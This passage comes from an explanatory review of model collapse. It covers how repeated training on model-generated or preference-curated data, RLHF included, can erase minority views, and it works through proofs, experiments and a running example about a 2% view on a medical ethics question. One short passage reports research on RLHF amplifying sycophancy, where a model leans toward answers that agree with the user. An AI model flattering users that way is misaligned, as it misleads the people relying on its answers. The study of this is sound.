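After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than 20% of the generated images as bags. But typical bags had fallen from about 10% of all images to less than 6%, or 57% of their original share.

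The noise made the classifier count some T-shirts as bags, which added about 2.3 percentage points to the bag class in an average round. But it also made about 70% of the typical bags atypical. The next model then learned from these images. The bag class kept its size because distorted images replaced clear ones.

The researchers added the noise themselves, and it accounts for more than half of the loss. Without it, typical bags kept 82% of their share. But rarer classes were at risk even without noise. In 16 further settings, bags made up between 1.25% and 12.5% of the real images, and each training set included between 16 and 76 real images. In 15 of these settings, more than a fifth of the chains ended with less than half of the typical bags they should have had. With 128 images per round, a training set that matched the real proportions would contain only one to eight typical bags, so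 some of this loss is probably sampling drift.

The pictures are tiny and the datasets are far smaller than those developers use, so the 57% is weak evidence about large models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on images. On the doctor question, 2% of a model's answers could still be labelled as the third view, so its share would look right. Many of those answers could nevertheless have become vague versions of the majority view, which people who hold the third view would no longer recognise as their own.

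### Some data lose more than others

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, studied why some datasets degrade more than others. They ran chains of 20 models of one to two billion parameters on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Each round added model-written and new human posts to a growing pool, and each model trained on a sample of 4,000 posts from it. This setup is closer to the web than full replacement is.

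On one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of each round's new posts came from the model. They fell further as this fraction rose to a half, then levelled off. Both also fell a good deal on one Reddit collection, but only a little on a second one and on a set of tweets by US senators. Wikipedia gave an odd result, with the largest drops at intermediate fractions.

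To find out which properties of the data mattered, the researchers divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Clusters with varied wording tended to deteriorate more, while those with high-quality text tended to deteriorate less. In several of the comparisons, clusters with varied meanings also tended to deteriorate less. These are correlations, and the sizes of the effects differ a lot between collections.

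When models were trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the properties of one source rarely predicted the loss in text from another. Only three of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed from one source to another. If the same holds for value questions, plentiful human data on one topic would do little to protect minority views on another, though the study did not test this.

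The part of the study closest to value judgments used the senators' tweets. Kovač and colleagues built five starting datasets, from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing, and had a larger language model rate the political lean of the generated tweets. Over the rounds, strongly left-wing and right-wing tweets became rarer and neutral ones became more common, while the shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. The tweets were still mostly about politics, so a change of topic alone doesn't explain the shift.

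The average political lean was a confusing measure of the loss of minority views. It moved toward the centre when the starting data leaned strongly to one side, further left when the data leaned moderately left, and from right to left when the data leaned moderately right. An average can also stay the same while both extremes disappear, because equal losses on the left and right cancel out.

This is the best evidence here that repeated training can make uncommon positions rarer, not just uncommon words, but it has clear limits. A senator can express a very common view in extreme terms, so a strongly worded tweet doesn't necessarily express a minority position. An automatic rater might also have scored a blander tone as a more moderate opinion. And every round started from a fresh base model, so some of the drift toward neutral text may reflect what those models tend to write anyway.

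### Do deployed models show collapse?

Repeated training on model-generated data can already happen outside the laboratory. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several earlier image generators in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

That shows that models are exposed to generated data, but not that the exposure has damaged them. None of the experiments above tested a deployed model, and the language models in them have at most about two billion parameters. Most of the text experiments also further trained an existing model instead of training each one from scratch. The chains also ran automatically to the end. As Kovač and colleagues point out, people may decide not to use a model that writes poor text, which would break the chain early. That protection works best against visible failures such as the jackrabbits, and would work much less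 well if a rare view disappeared while the answers still read well.

Narrow output from a commercial chatbot would not by itself show that repeated training on model-generated text reduced its variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that a single pass of post-training can remove most of a model's variety, so a chatbot can sound uniform without many rounds of such training. Developers also tend to change the data, model size and post-training together from one version to the next. Isolating the effect of repeated training would require comparing models that differ only in how much model-generated text they learned from, and testing them on rare cases taken from human data.

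## How much human data stops the loss?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, call the experimental results "strikingly inconsistent". Most of the proofs are compatible, even though their conclusions differ, because they hold different things fixed. Some researchers have proved that a model's error stays limited if its developer keeps the original human data, while others have proved that even 1% of model-made data can do lasting harm. These proofs mostly concern average error, which doesn't show whether a view held by 2% of people survives.

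### Why keeping old data limits the error

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* explains the effect of accumulation with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. A developer starts with M examples, each labeled with the true weighted sum plus random noise of variance σ². The developer estimates the weights, uses the fitted model to label the same inputs, adds new noise of the same variance and fits again. This is a very simple label loop, because only the labels come from the previous model.

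Because of the noise, the first model misses the true weights by some random error e_1. Under replacement, the second model sees only labels centred on the first model, so it inherits e_1 and adds an error e_2 of its own. After t rounds the total error is

e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_t

These errors are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up. If the model has d weights, the expected squared error after t rounds is

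t × σ²d/(M − d − 1)

This grows by the same amount every round, without limit.

Under accumulation, the model in round t trains on t batches of equal size. The older t − 1 batches are the ones that produced the previous model, so on their own they would give the same weights again. The newest batch is centred on the previous model too, and differs from it only by its noise. Since this batch is only one part in t of the data, its noise shifts the weights by e_t/t instead of e_t. The total error is then e_1 + e_2/2 + ... + e_t/t, and squaring gives

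σ²d/(M − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. After five rounds, the squared error is 5 times the first model's if new data replaces the old each round, and 1.46 times if the data accumulates.

Accumulation doesn't repair the first model's error, since e_1 stays in the total at full size. Its benefit also doesn't come only from making the dataset bigger. If the developer discards all the old data and has the newest model generate t times the original amount in round t, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit.

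The paper also tests this on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose under replacement, and stayed level or fell under accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues found similar results when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They also studied the repeatedly fitted bell curve, whose variance goes to zero under replacement. Under accumulation, with 100 samples per round, they calculated that the variance settles on average at about 98.4% of its original value.

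Kazdan and colleagues accumulated data but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it. The error usually levelled off, and it ended up between those of replacement and full accumulation. They also found that a little model-generated data can reduce error when human data is scarce, but any amount increases it when human data is plentiful. A developer with only eight human answers per view may therefore have a good reason to add predicted labels, despite the risks.

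In *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir study accumulation in a more general setting than linear regression or bell curves. They consider maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and prove that its estimates stay close to the truth under certain conditions. But Turgeman and Tirer point out in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) that the guarantee covers only a limited number of rounds for a given sample size. Covering more rounds requires a larger human sample at the start.

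### A sufficient share of human data

In another approach, the developer puts the whole original human dataset into every training set and adds a limited amount of output from the latest model. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that this is stable if

r(1 + Lε/a) < 1/2

Here r is the number of model-made examples per human example, and ε is the distance between the real data and the best model the chosen architecture can represent. L and a describe the shape of the training objective near that best model. If the architecture can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition becomes r < 1/2, so less than a third of the training set may come from the model. In that case, with one model-made example for every four human ones, each round reduces the error to at most a third of what it was before.

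The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a first model that is already good. A second theorem shows that, with finite samples, the model stays near the best one with high probability. The condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. In the paper's experiments, a generator of face pictures was stable only when r was below about one half, as the simple version of the condition suggests, but a generator trained on CIFAR-10 stayed stable even with equal amounts of human and model-made data.

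Stability here means that the loop returns to the best model the architecture allows. That model may leave out a minority, as a single bell curve does when fitted to one large and one small cluster of ratings. The loop can then be stable even though the minority never appears in the output.

Two papers from 2026 give less reason to expect that modest amounts of human data will stop the loss. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions are not enough, and that the effective amount needed is higher than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive fresh real data in every round. It finds that truncation, the error from cutting a mathematical process short, is enough by itself to move the models steadily away from the real data. Truncation acts as a bias rather than as drift, so fresh human data can dilute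 it, but each new model adds it again.

### When nobody can tell human and model data apart

The results so far mostly assume that the developer knows which data came from people. Text collected from the web is a mixture of new human and new model-made material, often without labels. Two recent papers study this case when data accumulates.

Suppose that, by bad luck, only 10 of the developer's first 1,000 human answers to the doctor question express the third view, instead of 20. The view's share of the pool is then 1%, one percentage point below the true 2%. Each round, the developer adds 1,000 answers, of which a fraction h come from people. On average, the model's answers repeat the pool's share, while the new human answers have the correct 2%. So each batch closes a fraction of the remaining gap equal to h times the fraction of the enlarged pool that the batch makes up. The batch makes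 up 1/2 of the pool after the first addition, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

Turgeman and Tirer prove that, for data that follows a bell curve in one or more dimensions, the estimates converge to the truth if and only if these fractions add up to infinity. Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, any constant human share above zero is enough. The human share can even shrink toward zero if it does so very slowly, for example in proportion to one over the logarithm of the round number. If it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root, part of the error is permanent.

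However, convergence can take a very long time. The middle column of the table shows the arithmetic for the doctor question, and the last column follows from Turgeman and Tirer's formula for the mean.

| Human share of each new batch | Gap remaining after five additions | Total data needed to halve the squared error, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 28% | 2 times as much |
| 25% | 68% | 4 times as much |
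| 10% | 86% | 32 times as much |
| 1% | 99% | about 10^15 times as much |

When people supply more than half of each new batch, the error falls at the same rate as with purely human data, though from a higher level. Below half, the smaller the human share, the more slowly the error falls. The error may also rise at first. In Turgeman and Tirer's example with 20 initial human samples and 10 new samples per round, the squared error rose by 25% before it began to fall when the human share was 10%, so a developer who stopped after five rounds could see only the rise.

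*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a much wider range of models. Suppose a model's error falls like N^(−p) when it is trained on N purely human samples. If people supply a constant share h of the new data, the error after t rounds falls at least as fast as the slower of t^(−p) and t^(−h), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and h are equal. When the model estimates the mean of a bell curve, p is one half, and the rate matches Turgeman and Tirer's.

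The rates are slow largely because the developer doesn't know which data is human. With a million samples in the pool and a human share of 5% to 10%, Turgeman and Tirer calculate that training on the mixture is only about as useful as training on a thousandth of its human samples alone. A developer who could pick out the human samples and train only on those would do far better. This is very hard for web text, but it should be easy for a dataset of value judgments, because the developer can record where each label came from when adding it.

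When several developers train on each other's output, having some human data doesn't protect a developer that also trains on data from a supplier with none. Wu and colleagues draw the models and data sources as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A model collapses, in their sense, if it receives data from a model with no path back to a stable source, such as human data. In one of their examples, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from a second model that trains only on itself.

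### Can a tiny share of model-made data do lasting harm?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove a result that seems to contradict those on accumulation. According to their abstract, when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, ever larger training sets may stop improving the model. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%.

They too use linear regression. Suppose a fraction λ of the labels comes from a model whose weights differ from the true ones by a fixed amount δ. With unlimited data, the fitted weights settle on a blend of the two sources:

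(1 − λ) × true weights + λ × (true weights + δ) = true weights + λδ

The λδ never goes away. If c² is the average squared difference between the true labels and the model's, leaving out noise, the test error with N examples is roughly

σ²d/N + λ²c²

More data shrinks only the first term, so any constant share of faulty data, whether 1% or 0.1%, leaves some error behind. But because λ is squared, this error can be very small. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% share leaves an error of 0.0001, which becomes the larger term only when there are more than 10,000 examples for each weight. At a 10% share, this happens above 100 examples per weight.

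The two sides study different questions about the error. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the share and quality of the synthetic data and ask whether the error goes to zero as the amount of data grows. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* fixes the size of each batch and examines whether the error goes to infinity as the number of rounds grows. The error in a loop can also stay bounded without reaching zero. Turgeman and Tirer prove that this happens when data accumulate without new human data, because the expected squared error of the mean always stays between one and two times its starting value.

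Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem that Dohmatob and colleagues describe, because the best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows. The problem is often worse in larger models, although their theory predicts that this reverses once a model is large enough relative to its data. In their experiment with GPT-2 language models, moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed improvement, and the researchers predict that performance will eventually level off. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also found that language models tended to perform worse when more of their pre-training data was synthetic.

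A small synthetic share barely affects the third view. If 1% of the answers come from a model that never gives this view, the view's share drops from 2% to 1.98%. The loss becomes serious when the model supplies most of the answers, as it would in a label loop meant to save human effort.

### Do the forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the bleakest predictions depend on conditions unlike those in which companies train their largest models. In many prominent collapse papers, the developer deletes all the data after each round. In practice, the researchers write, computing budgets grow, data quality improves, and datasets expand with both human and synthetic material. Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens.

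They also interpret the OPT-125m experiment on Wikipedia text differently from the people who ran it. In the preprint's version, error on human text rises at first, then falls and levels off at roughly 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which doesn't count as collapse under several definitions.

This critique seems convincing for large models trained on web text, which is its stated subject. It is less reassuring about a private set of value labels, because the owner might have no budget for new human labels and might never let the dataset grow.

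Later papers answer parts of the critique. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, which cites it, objects to judging collapse by an average over many runs, since developers normally get only one run. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that replacement is realistic. Xie and Hu still state in their 2026 review that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The formula from Dohmatob and colleagues supports this only if "collapse" includes a small, persistent error.

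Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish error averaged over all real data from error on the tail alone. Suppose the average error falls from 1.0 to 0.9 on the common 98% of cases but rises from 1.0 to 5.0 on the rare 2%. The overall average still improves slightly, to 0.98. They add that losing the tails could harm marginalised groups most.

### Does a limit on average error protect the 2%?

Accumulation limits the error, but the third view can still disappear within that limit. Error here is the sum of squared differences between a model's shares and the true 88%, 10% and 2%. A model that gives the third view's 2% to the majority has an error of 0.02² + 0.02², or 0.0008. A random sample of 100 human answers has an average error of about 0.0022 from chance alone, and the accumulation bound allows 1.64 times as much, about 0.0035, so a model could lose the third view completely without breaking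 the bound. With 1,000 answers per round, the bound is ten times tighter, and losing the third view in every run would break it.

If each model learns the shares perfectly and samples from them without bias, accumulation protects the third view well against sampling drift, for reasons that the bound doesn't capture. The 20 original answers never leave the pool, and chance moves the view's share up as much as down. With 1,000 answers per round, the share typically settles within about 0.4 percentage points of 2%.

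Accumulation is a poor remedy for bias. Suppose that decoding makes each model give the third view only half as often as it appears in the training data. Under replacement, the view's share of the training data falls from 2% to 0.06% in five rounds. Under accumulation, it falls to 0.9% after five additions and 0.2% after 99. The share keeps falling toward zero because the 20 original answers, though all still in the pool, make up an ever smaller part of it. The squared error never exceeds 0.0008.

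A constant share of new human answers prevents this slide to zero. If people supply half of every batch and the model gives the third view at half the rate found in its training data, the view settles at about 1.3% of that data. If people supply a tenth, it settles at about 0.36%. In this example, only fully human data would bring it back to 2%. The amount of human data needed therefore depends on how strong the bias is and how much loss is acceptable. Selecting outputs by preference would add a further bias, which these proofs do not cover.

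Experiments also show rare features disappearing while the error remains under control. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a simple image generator trained on celebrity faces had far lower error with accumulation than with replacement. Its pictures still varied in major respects such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, which appeared when the generator trained only on real pictures. In the clothing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, typical bags disappeared even with fresh real pictures in every round.

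### If the human data was biased from the start

Adding human data brings the models closer to that data, including its biases. Wang and colleagues prove that if every round's real data comes from the same biased distribution, the models converge to that distribution, at the same rates as before. Suppose the developer recruits people through a channel that people with the third view rarely use, so that only 1% of the human answers express it. More human answers from the same channel would bring the model to 1% more quickly and keep it there. The loop would be stable and the model would have low error on new answers from that channel, but the third view would have only half its true share.

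The same can happen without a skewed sample. If the developer wants reflective judgments but collects quick reactions, the loop converges to the distribution of quick reactions. Views that people tend to reach only after discussion would be too rare from the beginning, and adding more of the same human data would not correct this.

A developer who notices the problem can improve the sampling in later rounds. Wang and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate correction stops the early bias from persisting. But accumulation slows the recovery, because the old answers stay in the pool and the model keeps reproducing them. If the first 1,000 answers put the third view at 1% and all later human answers are unbiased, the table above applies again. With a human share of 25%, more than two thirds of the original gap remains after five additions. It may be better to remove or reweight the old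 answers than to keep everything.

Some supposedly human data also comes from models. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic material appears in benchmark datasets and even in annotations by paid crowd workers. If a chatbot wrote a third of the "human" answers, a human share that looks like 30% is only 20%. Recording the source of each label wouldn't reveal this, because the developer would have marked the chatbot's answers as human.

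## What changes when the outputs kept for training are chosen by preference?

The proofs about human data mostly assume that the next model trains on whatever its predecessor produces. In practice, people often choose which outputs to keep. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of their favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset of generated images, includes only the Midjourney pictures that users enlarged.

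Curation means choosing which model outputs to keep for training according to a preference. A developer running a label loop would be curating if reviewers saw several predicted labels for each question, each with a reason, and kept the one they found most convincing.

### How choosing shifts the shares

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe curation with a standard model of choice. Someone sees K candidates, x_1 to x_K. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), a number for how much that person likes it. The Bradley–Terry rule, extended to more than two options, gives the probability of picking candidate k:

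P(pick x_k) = e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + ... + e^(r(x_K)))

The rule leaves room for inconsistency. If two candidates differ in reward by 0.5, the better-liked one wins only about 62% of the time.

The next model trains on the picks. If it learns them perfectly, the share of each output x changes as follows:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

H(x) = average of K e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + sum of e^(r) over the K − 1 rivals)

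H(x) is an average over rivals that the current model might produce, so it equals K times the chance that x beats K − 1 random rivals. An output becomes more probable if it wins more than one time in K, and less probable if it wins less often.

When K is large, the rivals' sum is close to K times its average, and the update becomes simpler:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × e^(r(x)) / (average of e^(r) over the model's output)

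This is an exponential tilt toward higher reward. The denominator is the same for every output, so each round multiplies the odds of one output over another by e raised to the first output's reward minus the second's.

Suppose that reviewers mildly prefer answers expressing the majority view on lying to a dying patient, so that the other two views have a reward disadvantage of 0.5. Each round multiplies their odds against the majority view by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Over five rounds this comes to e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, and the 10% view falls to about 0.9%. With fewer candidates the fall is slower:

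| Candidates per choice | 10% view after five rounds | 2% view after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Very many | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Sampling drift, by contrast, does not consistently favor any view. With 1,000 answers per round, it would typically raise or lower the 10% view's share by about two percentage points over five rounds.

Curation also differs from low-temperature sampling because it selects outputs by reward, whereas low-temperature sampling makes uncommon outputs rarer because they are uncommon. If the 2% view had a reward advantage of 0.5 instead, it would grow to about 20% in five rounds with many candidates and be overrepresented relative to the population. But if the reviewers come from the same population and pick the answers they agree with, most of them will disfavour both minority views.

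### Where repeated choosing leads

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without real data, the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The rise stops only when all the remaining outputs have the same reward. Over many rounds, the model approaches a state where it produces only the highest-reward outputs it could produce at the start, in their original proportions to one another. Some variety can therefore survive, such as differently worded versions of the majority view that reviewers like equally well.

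The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the picture showed an airplane, the generator eventually produced almost only airplanes.

A second test used a seemingly neutral reward, the classifier's confidence in its best guess, regardless of class. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A developer who kept only the labels predicted with the highest confidence could unintentionally cause a similar loss of minority views if the predictor was less sure about them.

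Mixing real data into the training set limits the damage. When the researchers trained on one curated picture for every two real ones, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. They also proved that the model's outputs can drift only a bounded distance from the real data if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates people choose from. With four candidates, that means less than a quarter.

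In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) find the same threshold when reviewers differ in taste and choose inconsistently. Below it, the loop settles on a single stable mixture from any starting point. Without real data, the outputs with the highest average utility across reviewers take over, so including some dissenting reviewers doesn't by itself keep their views in the data. A small change in the rewards can also change which outputs win.

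These thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. In the doctor example with many candidates, the loop settles even when people supply little of the data, but not at the true proportions. If people supply half of every training set, the 10% view ends at about 7.3% and the 2% view at 1.5%. If people supply a tenth, the two views end at about 2.2% and 0.4%. Without curation or any other bias, a constant share of human data would bring them back to 10% and 2%.

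The result also depends on who chooses. Ferbach and colleagues point out that, according to the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of generated images with ratings, the raters were a narrow group, mostly from rich Western countries. The creators of a larger dataset then used a reward model trained on those ratings to select images.

### When the developer and the public both choose

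Generated material is often selected twice, first by a company choosing which outputs its model should learn from, then by users choosing which of the released model's outputs to share. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models this as a loop with an Owner and a Public, each with their own rewards. The Owner picks from the current output, the next model trains on those picks, and the Public picks from what that model produces. The Public's picks join a growing dataset, and the original human data eventually becomes a negligible part of it.

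The outcome depends on how far the favourites of the two sides, meaning the outputs with the highest reward for each, overlap:

- If both have the same favourites, everything else disappears at an exponential rate. A single shared favourite becomes the only output.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones survive. Suppose the Owner is equally happy with the first and second views on the doctor question, and the Public with the first and third. Only the first view remains.
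- If they share no favourites, the Owner's favourites set the range, and the Public's preference decides among them.

Closer agreement therefore does not protect variety. The paper's simulations, which used points on a plane and a simple generator, matched all three outcomes. A second experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with preferences about response length. Responses settled at about four words when the preferred ranges did not overlap. This only weakly supports the third outcome, because the paper gives the Owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another.

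The third outcome also depends on how the loop is set up. In the idealised version, each new model reproduces the Owner's picks exactly. If the Owner's next candidates instead came entirely from the Public's picks, and both sides chose among many candidates, each round would shift the shares towards views with a higher sum of the two rewards. The view with the highest sum would eventually dominate, regardless of who chose first.

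Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. If the Owner and the Public have different sets of favourites, no repeated curation of this kind can have all three of these properties:

1. Coverage: outputs that only the Owner favours and outputs that only the Public favours both keep a share above zero.
2. Symmetric influence: swapping the Owner's rewards with the Public's would not change the result.
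3. Independence from the starting point: any two initial models that can produce every output lead to the same result.

The paper presents this as a choice about which property to give up. But its results show that coverage fails whenever the favourites differ, so a designer who kept this mechanism could not save coverage by sacrificing another property.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, fixed rewards, perfect learning and a share of original data that falls to zero. The last assumption matters most for minority views. If human data makes up a constant share of every training set, any view in it keeps a share above zero, so coverage holds. With enough human data, the result also depends on that data rather than on the first model. If the selection also gave both sides' rewards equal weight, all three properties could hold at once.

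The predicted shares are only approximate when the model learns its training data imperfectly. Smoothing may bring back a view that had vanished, and poor learning may lose one that the selected outputs still contain.

### When people's preferences follow the model

The assumption that rewards stay fixed is also doubtful, because what people read can change their preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a biased writing assistant shifted its users' opinions on the topic they were writing about.

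In this setup, each output has a list of features, and a matching list of weights describes what users currently like. The reward is the overlap between the two lists. After each round, the weights move partway toward the average features of the new model's output. The model's output and its users' preferences can therefore reinforce each other.

Without human data, the process can end at any possible output, in an equilibrium where the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it exactly. With three distinct views on the doctor question, there are three such equilibria. Which one the process reaches depends on the starting point.

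According to the paper, even a slight initial preference is enough for an output to dominate eventually, but its convergence proof covers far fewer cases. If the three views share no features, the proof applies only to a view that starts with more than 87.5% of the model's answers, and only if users' preferences are already close to that view. The 88% view would barely qualify if users had many candidates to choose from and consistently picked the one they preferred.

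With enough human data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point. But at a moderate setting for how sharply users choose, this is proven only when people supply more than 99.7% of each training set. At the sharper setting used in the experiments, the proof allows only about one part in ten billion to be curated data. Wei and colleagues note that these are worst-case limits, and their experiments were stable with far less human data.

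In the main experiment, an image generator was trained for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. Without real pictures, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95%, and an initial preference for cats led to mostly cats. When real pictures made up 90% of each training set, the ten classes stayed close to equal with either initial preference. With half real pictures, the share of airplanes levelled off at around 50%.

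In these runs, users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so the results mostly show curation under nearly fixed preferences. At 30%, airplanes took over more slowly. The output was still varied early on, so users' preferences became more varied too, which weakened the selection. Once airplanes were common, preferences shifted back toward them and the output began concentrating on them again.

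GPT-2 gave similar results on news articles. After ten rounds without real articles, an initial preference for sports raised the share of sports articles above 90%. But the model also learned imperfectly, since it did not produce the four topics in equal numbers even when it trained entirely on real articles split equally among them.

The human data in this theory is a fixed set that users' changing preferences can't affect. Fresh human labels would be a weaker anchor if the people giving them had already moved toward the model's views.

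### Choosing human data to protect rare categories

A developer who can control the human data can use it to guarantee minimum shares. Wei and colleagues set a floor for each category they want to protect, then search for the cheapest human dataset that meets all the floors. Their method assumes the worst, namely that the curated data contributes nothing to a protected category. The condition for distinct categories is then simple:

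human share of the training set × category's share of the human data ≥ floor

If people supply half of each training set, 4% of their answers must express the third view to keep it at 2%, so the developer must deliberately over-represent that view. The method finds the cheapest suitable mix of categories for each possible human share, then selects the share with the lowest total cost.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with an initial preference for airplanes. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to make up at least 8% of the output each, and assigned these classes high collection costs. After 20 rounds:

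| Human data | Human share | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met every floor for about a third less than the equal mix that also did. But it contained no pictures of birds, cats, deer or dogs, because nobody had set a floor for those classes. A method like this protects only the minority positions that someone has already identified.

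It worked less well for text. The researchers wanted world news to make up at least 15% of GPT-2's output. Because the model learned imperfectly, they raised the target in the calculation to 40%, and about 44% of the designed human data was world news. Even when people supplied 90% of the training set, world news made up only 14% of the output. An equal mix of topics produced 12% at lower cost.

### One round of preference training

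A single round of preference training can shift the shares as much as many rounds of curation. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a reward model that developers fit to people's comparisons of answers. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

new probability of x ∝ starting probability of x × e^(r(x)/β)

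Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of curation with many candidates produce the same exponential tilt as RLHF with β = 1/t. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to 10 to 100 rounds at the same reward scale. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the starting model gives equally often, a model fully optimized at β = 0.1 gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

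In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically disregards minority preferences. They show that this can happen even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. When β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, the trained model's preferences are the starting model's preferences multiplied by the raters' preferences, then rescaled to sum to 1.

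Suppose a starting model gives the majority answer 88% of the time and a competing answer 12% of the time, and 88% of raters prefer the majority answer. Although both figures are accurate, RLHF counts the majority twice, once from the starting model and once from the ratings, so the competing answer drops from 12% to 1.8% (0.12² / (0.12² + 0.88²)). Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model would make this loss worse, because a model trained only to maximise reward would always give the majority answer, even if raters split 51 to 49.

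In experiments with two language models, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one of two answers, while the reward model was more balanced. Differences in the answers' length may explain much of this, because longer texts are less probable. The finding therefore concerns particular texts and isn't direct evidence about opinions.

Their remedy gives the model a bonus for keeping its output varied. Without restrictions, this bonus made one model produce gibberish, so they limited it to text to which the starting model assigned a high enough probability. The limited version reduced the mismatch with the preferences encoded in the reward model by 29% in one language model and 41% in the other.

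Slocum and colleagues instead split the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control variety separately from closeness to the starting model. One setting gives proportional representation in theory, but answer quality was best between that setting and standard training. They also argue that some majority bias can be desirable, because it filters out errors when raters disagree by mistake. For value questions, a developer would first have to separate mistakes from real disagreement.

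More recent work suggests that selecting outputs by preference can also discard popular answers. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia which answers were acceptable. For 79% of 107 prompts, a majority supported more than one answer, so selecting a single winner would discard answers that most raters accepted. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how optimising for raters' preferences can magnify their bias toward answers that agree with the user.

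In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models trained to favour one view can still express the opposing view when asked. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. When trained directly on the favoured answers, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at answering from the opposing side when explicitly told to.

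In most failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the opposing view. Training Llama-3.1 further on recognition alone raised its success at following either side from near zero to over 90% on new questions, though its default answers mostly stayed one-sided. This setup is more extreme than ordinary RLHF because every training example favoured the same side. Still, a developer can't assume that prompting will recover a view missing from a model's usual answers.

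Dierking and colleagues also propose giving the model a target share for each perspective and penalising departures from it. In theory, every perspective with a target share then keeps a share above zero however strongly the reward favours another, though that share can be very small. In two preliminary tests, this moved the mix of views on one cultural dimension closer to its target while the model learned to favour one side of another dimension.

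## Is predicting labels different from generating text?

When a model is trained repeatedly on model-predicted labels, the developer supplies the questions, so only the answers can narrow. Repeated training on generated text can also change the subject, as when OPT-125m's output drifted from church towers to jackrabbits. This can't happen to a model that assigns one of three views on lying to a dying patient, because both the question and the possible answers are fixed.

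Repeated training on predicted labels is therefore easier to analyse than repeated training on generated text, but it isn't necessarily safer. A minority view can vanish in one round or survive indefinitely, depending on how the developer turns predictions into labels.

### From a prediction to a label

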